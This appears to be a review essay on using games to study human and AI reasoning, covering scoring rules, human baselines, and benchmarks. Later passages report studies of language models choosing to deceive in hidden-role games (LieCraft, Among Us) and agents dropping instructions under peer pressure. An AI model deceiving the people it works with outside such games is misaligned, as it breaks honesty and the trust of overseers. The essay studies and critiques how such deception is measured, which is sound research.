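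Human play also helps observers interpret a program's moves. Murphy notes that people can read some of DeepNash's Stratego moves as bluffs because they look like human bluffs. The resemblance doesn't prove intent, but in a game that nobody has played, observers would have no human moves to compare with the program's.

*Using games to understand the mind* (2024) adds that games are intuitive and fun, so they attract more participants, and more varied ones, than ordinary laboratory tasks. But fun also gives players a motive that the researcher didn't supply. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other for possible rewards. Players could offer a draw, and opponents refused 59 of the 142 offers. Their choices depended mostly on the value of the position, but they also tended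 to play on in slightly worse positions when the game was fun. The analysis was exploratory and the offers were few, but it suggests that people can play for enjoyment as well as points.

Collaborative Battleship shows the practical difficulties of studying human players. Grand and colleagues needed two people online at once, so participants might wait up to ten minutes for a partner. The researchers wrote a tutorial, put a time limit on each move, and ended the study for anyone who ran out of time and then didn't confirm that they were still there. They also excluded people who had played in earlier trials of the game. The study produced 126 games, whereas a language model can play 54 for each version of a Captain with no wait for a partner.

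One of these precautions may have changed the behaviour under study. The instructions told participants that their bonus depended on asking thoughtful questions, and that copied questions or rapid shooting would forfeit it. Human Captains therefore had a reason to ask questions even when they didn't need the answers. They asked about eight per game, and may have asked some of those to secure the bonus. The models' instructions contained no such condition. Paying one group of people by hits and misses alone would show how much the condition affected their questions.

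### InfoChess's concessions

Murphy wanted InfoChess both to isolate the search for the king and to be playable by people. Murphy gave the king a separate move partly because people hardly moved it otherwise. The change also made it easier to write simple programs that played competitively. But players now give up nothing to hide, so the game can't show how much of their view they would sacrifice to stay hidden.

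The size of the board and the number of pieces were another compromise. More pieces would give players more choices, but would also let them see so much of the board that little would be left to find. Murphy expects bigger boards with more kinds of piece to produce richer play, but people would find them harder to keep track of. Even on an ordinary chessboard, players already need a belief about 64 squares on every turn.

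The scoring rule has the largest effect on what the game can measure. A player scores the probability they placed on the king's true square. Murphy chose this rule so that people could name one square each turn instead of filling in 64 numbers.

### A score that rewards the best guess

Suppose a player thinks the king is on one of three squares, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If *p* stands for the player's real belief and *q* for the probabilities they report, their expected score is

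expected score = Σ *p* *q*

where the sum runs over the squares. Reporting the real belief earns

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

Putting everything on the first square gives an expected score of 0.5. No report can do better, because the reported probabilities add up to one, so the expected score is a weighted average of the true probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them, 0.5. The rule is therefore not a proper scoring rule, since a player expects a higher score by exaggerating than by reporting their true belief.

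Murphy describes spreading the probability and naming one square as equivalent on average. This is true if all the possible squares are equally likely, or if the player picks a square at random according to their belief. For example, a player who gives three squares probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and names each that often, is right 38% of the time, which matches the average from spreading the probability. But a player who always names the likeliest square does better than both, because they are right 50% of the time.

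This matters for any contest between people and Murphy's programs, because the stronger programs report the whole distribution from their belief network. A person who held the same belief but named only the most likely square would score 0.12 points more on a turn like this one. If all 25 turns were like it, the person would finish 3 points ahead despite knowing no more than the program. Having the programs also name their most likely square would remove this advantage.

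Two well-known proper rules would reward an honest report. If *k* is the true square, they are

logarithmic score = log₂ *q*(*k*)

quadratic score = 2*q*(*k*) − Σ *q*²

Under the logarithmic rule, reporting *q* when the player believes *p* lowers the player's score by D(*p* ‖ *q*) on average, the same divergence that appears in Murphy's oracle cross entropy. Under the quadratic rule, the average reduction is the sum of the squared differences between *p* and *q*. Under both rules, the reduction is zero only for an honest report.

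| Report | InfoChess score | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.38 | −1.49 | 0.38 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | −1.82 | 0.24 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | minus infinity | 0 |

(All scores are averages over where the king might be.)

The logarithmic rule is hard for people to use because a player who leaves the true square blank loses an unlimited amount, so they would have to put some probability on every square the king could occupy. The quadratic score always lies between −1 and 1, but it depends on every number the player enters, so naming a single square is usually a mistake.

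InfoChess's rule avoids these problems but ignores most of the player's belief. Consider a player who has narrowed the king down to two equally likely squares, and another who puts 0.5 on one square and 0.05 on each of ten others. The entropy of the first belief is 1 bit. The entropy of the second is

½ × log₂ 2 + 10 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 ≈ 2.66 bits

Both players do best by naming a square with probability 0.5, so both expect half a point that turn. Their expected scores would be −1 and −2.66 under the logarithmic rule, and 0.5 and 0.275 under the quadratic rule.

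The difference may show up later in an InfoChess game, since the first player has only two squares to check. The score therefore rewards information indirectly over many turns, but on any one turn it measures how often the player's best guess is right. The square a person named doesn't show a researcher how uncertain that person was.

### How people respond to a proper rule

A proper scoring rule works only if people respond to it as the theory assumes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether they do, using a rule that turns a quadratic score into a chance of winning a prize. Paying in chances rather than money is meant to keep the rule proper even for people who dislike risk.

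Students saw a red urn and a blue urn. The computer picked one at random, and the students knew the probability that it would pick red. They then had to report that probability. A student who reported *q* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red, and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. There was no skill involved in forming the belief, because the right answer was on the screen. If the chance of red was 80%, the options included these:

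| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honest reporting gives the best overall chance of winning. Reporting 70% instead lowers that chance by only one percentage point, and it raises the chance of winning in the unlucky case from 36% to 51%.

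About 60 students played ten rounds in each version of the experiment. The researchers told all of them that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for any report they considered, and 41.5% of its reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Of the students who saw the exact chances, 15% were honest in every round, compared with half of those who didn't.

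The false reports in the informed group tended to lie between the truth and 50%. One student explained that a report of 50% meant a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. In another version, Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and let people choose among the pairs of chances. Most still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance, so the payoffs, rather than confusion about what a belief is, drew people toward the middle.

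Two further versions support this explanation. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards 50%, although 32.5% of reports were still false. A fourth group started without the numbers but learned its chances of winning after each round. Although practice usually helps people understand a game, this group's false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

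The students were copying a number from the screen, which is much easier than working out where a king has gone. They also revised their beliefs after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and seeing the numbers again moved their reports towards the middle, though by less. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, students who saw the numbers reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who didn't.

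These distortions can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on whether men and women differ in how confident they are of winning a contest. Without the numbers, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

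This evidence makes Murphy's choice easier to defend, though not on the grounds that the rule is proper. The original confidence experiment paid people $1 for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four, which is much like naming a square in InfoChess. This method reveals only which outcome a person thinks is most likely, but it is easy to explain, and Danz and colleagues expected it to give more reliable answers than their own rule would with the numbers shown. Both the original experiment and a later one with 263 people found the confidence gap.

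InfoChess's rule still lets players hedge, however. A player who thinks two squares are equally likely can split the probability between them for a certain half point, or put it all on one square and score either a whole point or nothing. Both options have the same average score, so a person's choice reflects their taste for risk as much as their uncertainty. The safest reading of a human player's report is that the square with the most probability is their best guess.

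A researcher could ask players for a full belief on a few turns, outside the main score, and tell them only that an accurate report pays best. Danz and colleagues got their most accurate data this way, but they find it "jarring to the general philosophy of incentivized decision-making" to hide from people how they are paid. As a compromise, they described how the prize was decided but left out the numbers, and 24.5% of reports were false. Programs don't pose this problem, because the researcher can read their beliefs directly.

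### Stopping players from asking for everything

People also look for ways around the rules. In earlier studies that used Battleship, a player could in principle have asked "What are the coordinates of all the ships?" One of these studies limited participants to questions with one-word answers, but Grand and colleagues point out that a string such as "RedB1B3PurpF4F7" could pass for one word. Their players earned money for hits and played six games with the same partner, so they had a motive and the time to invent a code.

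Grand and colleagues limited the Spotter to answering "yes" or "no". Under this rule, researchers don't have to judge which questions are fair, because each answer carries at most one bit however the question is coded. There are about a billion possible boards, so finding the right one takes up to 30 bits. Fifteen questions supply at most 15 bits, or about 8 if the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time. Some of the information therefore has to come from shots, and the Captain still has a real choice between asking and shooting.

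The limit applies only to the Spotter. Captains could type anything, and a surprising number used the question box to chat. One opened a game with a pep talk before asking about a block of squares. The pair who had argued over a "lie" continued in the next game, when the former Spotter, now Captain, used a question to write "Nobody lied". The researchers hadn't planned for these messages, but they are evidence of how people judge a partner's reliability, and a fixed menu of questions would have prevented them.

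The yes-or-no rule also makes people's questions less natural. A person who would normally ask how long the red ship is has to ask whether it is longer than three squares, and then perhaps ask again. One Captain still asked "where are the ships?", which the Spotter had no way to answer. The game therefore measures skill at dividing up possibilities more than skill at deciding what one needs to know.

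### Hard for people, simple enough to model

In InfoChess and Battleship, the designers restricted the rules so that a move would show what a player was doing. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues instead chose simple rules and relied on a detailed model of the player. They wanted to know whether skilled players think further ahead. Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to predict individual players' moves, while standard laboratory tasks need too few steps for anyone to plan far ahead.

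Their game lies in between. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game takes a minute to learn but has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Nothing is hidden and there is no luck, so players don't have to gather information or detect bluffs.

The model rates a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It then explores possible continuations, starting with the most promising, and drops those it rates poorly. To make human-like mistakes, it adds random error to its ratings and sometimes leaves a pattern out of the count. van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person and used it to predict moves they had left out of the fitting. It predicted 40.8% of these moves exactly. People who watched clips of games could tell the model's play from human play only 55.4%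 of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their rating rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which is enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. In the fitted model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer patterns accounts for 46. Estimated planning depth rose by about one move.

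This separates planning from attention without a second version of the game, but how well it does so depends on the model's accuracy. The model's estimate of planning depth is four to six moves, more than people say they plan. The researchers explain that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and adding a rule for stopping early lowers the estimate. Estimated depth still increases with practice after this change and others, so the increase is more trustworthy than the depth itself. In a test with time limits, people who had 20 seconds per move seemed to plan further than those who had 5, but they played no better. According to the model, this is because they also overlooked more.

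The game's simple rules made it possible to collect a lot of data. The company Peak put the game in a mobile app, where 1.2 million people played it. In a sample of 1,000 of them, planning depth again rose with experience. The app's users also got better at judging which patterns mattered, which the laboratory group did not. The app's users had started out worse at this, so a study of laboratory volunteers alone would have missed this kind of learning. The game is also easy enough that *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* could use it with patients who have damage to the front of the brain.

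Unlike in most of the games so far, the players also weren't paid according to how well they played. The laboratory players earned a flat $12 an hour, and the app's users played for pleasure. Experimental economists would worry that such players might not try to win, but both groups improved, which suggests that most of them were trying.

### Games whose rules are the puzzle

Most designers work hard to explain the rules to people, but *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) withholds both the rules and the goal in its 70 games in order to measure discovery. The player sees a short string of text, usually has fewer than ten possible actions, and has to work out what each action does. In one game, a player has learned that using a held "n" builds a bridge, but then meets a gap that the bridge can't cross. The player experiments in a practice area and finds that standing on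 a "~" makes the bridge three times as long.

The researchers recruited players from among their own contacts, academics, professors' students and groups of puzzle enthusiasts. Some players spent more than an hour on a single game, and one reported trying to solve the puzzles during dinner. Each of the 70 games was beaten by at least one person on their first attempt. Only first attempts counted, because players were meant to discover the rules and returning players would already know them.

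Among the language models that played all 70 games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won the most, with 50. The weakest, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, won one game. The tests ran from May to August 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

It would be a mistake to conclude that people scored 70 and the best model 50. The human figure counts a game as beaten if anyone beat it. If thirty people try a game and each has a one in ten chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

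1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Most models, by contrast, played each game once. Pooling the models in the same way raises their total to 57. Battleday and colleagues say they collected human play to confirm that people could beat the games, not to draw general conclusions about people. Because the volunteers enjoy puzzles, the result is even weaker evidence of how an average person would do.

The researchers' best evidence that the games test discovery comes from a matched control. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules. When they added a short description of the rules and the goal, but no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the practice area. Gemini had therefore been held back by not knowing the rules and the goal, rather than by trouble planning or keeping track of the game. The control doesn't show whether Gemini had chosen poor experiments or drawn the wrong conclusions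 from good ones.

A game's form can favour people or models even when its logic stays the same. ARC-AGI-3, another set of games with unexplained rules, shows its worlds as coloured grids, which suit human eyesight. Battleday and colleagues rebuilt five of its games as strings of text. Gemini won all five and took 29 steps per level on average, against 47 for people, although the medians were nearly equal. The human advantage in efficiency reported for the original games didn't appear in the text versions. The comparison is rough, because some of the original puzzles depend on space and text couldn't fully reproduce them. Text may handicap people as much as grids handicap language models, so a designer who wants to compare people with models should probably test both forms.

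### Familiar games and new ones

People learn a familiar game quickly, and researchers can use what players already know about it to interpret their moves. But language models may know the game too. Recall of published conventions probably explained much of Claude Fable 5.1's success with the Hanabi bot. A new game avoids this problem, but researchers may then be studying how people play while they are still confused.

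Collins and colleagues found that people playing a game for the first time seem to look only about one step ahead. The researchers made 121 variants of noughts and crosses by changing the board size, the length of the winning line, or whether completing a line wins or loses. They compared people's moves with two models. One looks a single step ahead and checks whether a move helps its own line or blocks the opponent's. The other, modelled on the work with four-in-a-row, searches about five moves deep and evaluates positions more expertly. Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model predicted people's choices better, and it was the best description of play in 37 of the 41 games tested. Noughts and crosses itself, which the players already knew, was among the games it described less well.

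The two models differ in judgement as well as depth, so this comparison doesn't show that depth alone explains the result. But when people predicted the results of games they hadn't played, adding depth to the simple model made it fit their predictions worse. The one-step model's advantage also shrank towards the end of games, when there were fewer moves to consider.

A human baseline depends on how much practice people had. The learned agent in InfoChess trained on tens of thousands of games. First-time players would probably look one step ahead, and comparing them with the agent would mix up differences in skill at finding the king with differences in experience. Recording people over several sessions, as van Opheusden and colleagues did, would show whether they were still improving.

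Games also lose their novelty once models can train on them. Battleday and colleagues published 21 of their games and kept 49 private. Gemini did about equally well on both groups, as expected, because it played them before any were published. If a later model does much better on the published games than on the private ones, it may have learned them from its training data.

Even an unpublished game may not be entirely new to its players. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their games belong to a type most people know. Battleday and colleagues suspect that new games are also partly familiar to language models, which now train on so many small games that a new one often resembles a mixture of old ones.

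InfoChess combines the two approaches. Anyone who plays chess already knows which way a rook and a bishop look, and there is no published strategy for a model to recall. But knowing chess could also mislead people, because in this game a rook moves only one square and captures are not allowed. A version with the same rules but abstract pieces would test this. If chess players who had practised both versions did worse with the familiar pieces, their chess habits would be interfering.

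## Whether findings carry over to richer settings

An isolating game removes the goals that compete with the mechanism under study, but richer settings include them. For example, an InfoChess player never has to choose between seeing more of the board and saving a rook. A player who does face that choice might look for information differently, and a good InfoChess player might make the choice badly.

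### Many narrow games and no theory

Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist, made the classic version of this objection in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973). He admired his colleagues' individual experiments in psychology but didn't expect the answers to add up to an account of how a mind works. Psychologists would find an effect, turn it into an either/or question, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once, and then run finer and finer experiments to answer it.

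One of his reasons, which applies directly to games, is that people can do the same task by several methods and pick one that suits their goal and the details of the task. An experiment therefore shows the method that suits that experiment. If a player searches for a king in one way when nothing else matters and in another way when pieces are at risk, adding the risk changes the mechanism. In Invisible Chess, for example, Bud and colleagues gave one program a very large weight on hiding. It won few of its games, but it might have done very well in a game scored on hiding.

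Newell recommended building complete models of how a person does a task, and suggested explaining all of one complex task, such as chess. The model of four-in-a-row players by van Opheusden and colleagues comes close to this, though for a much simpler game.

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues took up Newell's complaint in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* (2022). They argue that two studies of the same question usually differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell why their results disagree. They propose listing the features on which experiments could differ, treating each combination as a point in a design space, and running experiments at a sample of those points. Researchers then fit a theory to the results and test it by predicting the results of designs they haven't yet run.

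For Collaborative Battleship, the features might include the penalty for asking a question, the Spotter's error rate and the size of the board. Six features with five values each would give 15,625 designs, far too many to run with pairs of people but perhaps not with language models. An isolating game is one point in this space of designs, where every rival goal has zero weight, and researchers can measure how quickly its results change as those weights rise. The proposal's weakness is that researchers have to choose the features, and a sample of designs can't reveal the effect of one they didn't think to vary.

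### Laboratory games and behaviour in the field

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, tested whether simple games about how people treat others predict what people do elsewhere. Cox's investment game belongs to this family. They had the same people play several of these games, then compared each person's choices with that person's behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour. Choices in the games explained both poorly.

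*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the 2019 experiment found no significant correlation between the games and field behaviour. The 2019 study also included a review of earlier studies, in which only 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field were statistically significant and the average correlation was 0.14. At that average, one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other (0.14 squared).

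Noise explains some of the weak correlation, because one donation on one day is a poor guide to how generous someone is. But even if chance caused half the variation in each measure, the true correlation would be 0.28, twice the observed one, and would account for only 8% of the variation.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to close the gap using the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Some days after playing, participants came back for unrelated tasks and were paid €15 in notes and coins that let them donate almost any part of it. They left one at a time, about three minutes apart, and had to cross a square where an assistant was collecting for a charity. A few weeks later they received an email that appeared unconnected with the study and linked to volunteering opportunities.

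Across three experiments, the researchers made the game more like the encounter in the square. The recipient became someone in real need, and players earned the money they divided and gave it face to face. As these features accumulated, the correlation with donations in the square rose sharply, but the correlation with interest in volunteering did not, although both involved charity.

The realism also made the game worse at isolating a motive. A person may give to a collector in the square out of generosity or because refusing is embarrassing, and a face-to-face game mixes the two motives in the same way.

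### What a causal claim requires

Predicting who will give is a different task from finding out why people give. Suppose everyone gives €2 less when they have earned the money, both in a game and in the square. The effect carries over exactly, even if the amounts people give in the two settings are uncorrelated. The field studies are therefore strong evidence against using these games to rank people, but weaker evidence against conclusions drawn from comparing two versions of a game.

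An isolating game tests a causal claim, and the claim has to hold wherever its conditions are met, including in an artificial setting. In the bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people made generous offers even to a computer, so fairness could not be the whole reason for their generosity. Few people ever haggle with a computer, but the fairness explanation still implied that they would not be generous to one. An everyday negotiation could not have tested this, since fairness and the fear of refusal would both have been present.

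Wang and Navarro-Martinez favour more realistic games, but they grant that games without context also let evidence build up quickly, because different research groups can use them in the same way.

The defence supports less than researchers sometimes want it to. The refutation in the bargaining experiment stands whatever happens in richer settings, but the 27-cent drop in offers when a computer replaced the person is weak evidence of how much fairness matters in a wage negotiation. An explanation that survives one artificial test may also fail the next.

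### Training in one set of games and testing in others

Researchers can also test whether training a language model in artificial games helps it elsewhere. Shen and colleagues trained their model on three types of planning problem and tested it on eight types it hadn't practised. Its score, which can range from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.63 on new problems of the same general kind. It rose by 0.24 on problems with a different structure of decisions, and by 0.16 on problems that restricted what the model could inspect.

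The evaluation also includes three outside tests that share no tasks or tools with the training. One measures how well a model uses software functions in general. In another, the model plans trips of several days within a budget. In the third, it runs an online shop for a simulated year, handling orders, returns and delayed payments. The larger Qwen3.7-Max provides a comparison.

| Test | Before training | After training | Qwen3.7-Max |
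|---|---|---|---|
| Using software functions, average score | 61.25 | 64.08 | – |
| Quality of travel plans | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.891 |
| Simulated shop, average final balance | 54,294 | 182,844 | 165,224 |

The most striking result is from the shop, where the trained model took between 1,147 and 1,825 turns to finish a year, while its training problems had averaged about 60 turns. But there were only five runs before training and five after, and one of the five before training ended in bankruptcy. If the bankrupt run ended with nothing, the other four averaged about 68,000, and the trained model still made 2.7 times as much.

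All three outside tests report only scores, so they show that something useful carried over but not what it was. A shop can make more money because the model checks its stock at better moments, plans its cash better or loses track less often over a thousand turns. On the artificial problems, the smallest gain came where inspection was restricted, so there is reason to doubt that better information gathering explains most of the improvement. Shen and colleagues could test this by training one copy of the model with the numbers shown and another with them hidden, then running both in the shop. The result would point to information gathering only if the second copy did better.

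They also enlarged one type of problem from 6 items over 5 periods to 11 items over 11 periods. Training raised the score from 0.432 to 0.843 at the smallest size and from 0.085 to 0.946 at the largest. But they trained a separate copy at each size, so this doesn't show that practice on small problems helps with large ones.

### The same rules under ten stories

A designer can make a game richer without adding a rival goal, by giving it a story. In game theory, the story is irrelevant if the payoffs stay the same. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is also irrelevant to how language models play. They built a new game, partly to avoid ones that models might have memorised, and gave it ten themes.

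At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors. They play cards that help or harm the mission, discuss what happened and may accuse someone of defecting. Cooperators gain by helping the mission and by accusing a defector correctly. Defectors gain by harming it, and earn a large bonus if they do enough damage without the cooperators catching any of them. In the fantasy theme, the players are on a quest. In the insurance theme, cooperators approve claims fairly and defectors deny them for profit.

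The table shows how often five of the twelve models chose to cooperate.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | Energy | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% | 87% | 86% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 | 80% | 42% | 97% | 82% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 15% | 100% | 12% | 95% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 20% |

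Each model played at least 30 three-mission games in every theme, with payoffs drawn from the same ranges, so gaps as large as Gemma's can't be due to chance. Average cooperation across all twelve models ranged from 54% in the finance theme to 86% in the insurance theme.

Olson and colleagues suspected that models play a part when a setting is obviously a game, and so deceive more freely than they would at work. Qwen2.5's behavior fits this idea, since it cooperated far less in the fantasy theme than in any other. But Gemma3-27B cooperated more in the fantasy theme than in finance or policing. A researcher therefore can't measure deception in a fantasy game and apply the same correction to every model to estimate how deceptive it would be in real life.

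The results also challenge the assumption behind induced value, that the experimenter's payoffs outweigh whatever else a player cares about. Changing the story moved Gemma from 12% to 100%, even though the best choice stayed the same. Multiplying every payoff by ten made little difference to most of the eight models tested with larger rewards, which is reasonable because this also leaves the best choice unchanged.

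It is unclear which features of the stories mattered, because each theme changes the vocabulary, the harm done by defecting and the familiarity of the situation at once. The criminal gang theme also reverses the moral roles, since the defectors side with the police. Keeping the hospital theme and varying only how much patients suffer would isolate one of these differences. The figures also measure how often models chose to deceive, which may depend on the story more than their skill at deceiving does. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, though the experiment is easy to repeat.

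### Measuring beliefs inside a full game

Researchers can also leave a game complicated and measure the mechanism during play. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) does this with Among Us, a game in which crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while one or two hidden impostors kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. An impostor can win by lying well, but also by killing quickly or staying out of sight until time runs out.

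Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 language models. Before and after each discussion, every player stated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. The measure of an impostor's deception is

deception = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

Suppose three crewmates suspect the impostor with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% before a meeting, and 30%, 50% and 40% after it. Average suspicion rises from 30% to 40%, so the impostor scores −0.10.

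When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had a negative average, from −0.167 to −0.005. Mirakhor also rated 20 models by their wins against other models. Crewmate ratings correlated at 0.81 with accuracy in identifying impostors. Impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deception and 0.47 with a score that combines killing and surviving. Two other rating systems gave similar results for impostors. Mirakhor concludes that ratings based on wins miss deception entirely.

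The general point is sound, but "entirely" is too strong. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60. The correlation also varied with the number of players, from 0.07 with four crewmates and two impostors to 0.48 with five crewmates and one impostor. In the games with one impostor, deception correlated with the ratings about as strongly as survival did.

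A negative score doesn't prove that a lie failed, either. Crewmates share evidence in a meeting, so suspicion of a guilty player would tend to rise whatever that player said. If suspicion would have risen from 30% to 55% with the impostor silent, an impostor who held it to 40% deceived the others quite well. The model that averaged −0.005 had a standard deviation of 0.150, so suspicion must have fallen noticeably in some of its meetings. A lie's effect could be measured by replaying the meeting from the same point with the impostor silent and comparing the change in suspicion.

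The measurements also don't show who changed the crewmates' minds. Mirakhor records beliefs only at the start and end of a meeting, and several players speak several times in between. The measure of a speaker's influence is the change in everyone else's voting plans, so two speakers in the same meeting get nearly the same credit.

The game is also less natural because the software guides what models say. Many models confessed to murders or invented impossible movements, so Mirakhor's software gives each impostor an alibi and a menu of three lies. It also rejects statements that break certain rules and assigns the speakers roles in the debate. These changes raised the share of impostors' statements that contained a false alibi from 17.8% to 54.6%. The study therefore measures how well models choose and defend a lie more than how well they invent one.

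Other evidence supports the suspicion that winning is not a reliable sign of deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that impostors mostly gave vague answers instead of lying outright. They were vague more often under pressure, but it rarely helped them win. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that a high ranking in the game Secret Mafia can reflect opponents' mistakes as much as strategic skill.

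Results from rich games can also conflict. In LieCraft, models that were better at accusing defectors were also better at sabotage. In Among Us, models that were better at spotting impostors did worse as impostors, with a correlation of −0.62. Mirakhor measured this correlation in games between copies of one model, so a model that was good at spotting impostors had to deceive crewmates that were equally good at it. LieCraft mixed different models in the same game. This difference in opponents could account for the whole disagreement. Almaatouq and colleagues want to prevent this kind of confusion by varying such features deliberately.

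### Tracing which actions contributed

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures cooperation by working backwards from success. In an online fantasy world, teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents carry out tasks such as mining ore, smelting it and forging swords. To keep the focus on teamwork, a single command handles an entire fight or harvest.

When a team succeeds, another language model marks the action that completed the task, then works back round by round, marking each earlier action that made a marked one possible. The score is the share of all actions that are marked. In one task, a lumberjack passed logs to a woodworker and a wizard, who used them to craft what the team needed. Of the 27 actions, 12 contributed, for a score of 44%.

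The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.320, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its actions contributed to success. That is misleading, because they count every failed task as zero. The average is roughly the success rate multiplied by the share of useful actions in successful games:

| Model | Tasks completed | Useful actions when successful | Reported score |
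|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.609 | 0.320 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.653 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.571 | 0.206 |

Most of the difference in the reported scores comes from how often the models succeeded, which was already known. When they succeeded, well over half of their actions were useful, and Claude wasted the fewest.

A trace also depends on how the judge assigns causes. One person checked 84 of the judgements and agreed with 69. Following a chain of events doesn't show whether the team would have succeeded without a particular action, for example because a second lumberjack was already bringing logs. Deleting the action and rerunning the rest of the game would show this. The score also doesn't separate cooperation from solitary work, since a miner's tenth swing of the pickaxe counts as much as handing over the ore.

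Shu and colleagues got better causal evidence by turning off messages in the game. Gemini then completed 22.9% of tasks, compared with 52% with messages on. The two figures may not cover the same tasks, because 22.9% matches 8 out of 35, and some of the other experiments used a set of 35 tasks. Gemini completed 54.3% of that set with messages on, so the drop is large either way. Counting messages would have given a different impression, since GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many as Gemini and completed fewer tasks.

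Other designers also make a controlled change inside a rich setting. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a third side to the hidden-role game Werewolf, with the opposite interest in how others respond to signs of deception. A player who notices deception must then work out which side the deceiver is on, so simply voting against suspicious players no longer works. *AgentCollabBench* uses 900 realistic tasks in software and data engineering, each built to test one risk, such as a false belief spreading through a team or an agent dropping an instruction under peer pressure.
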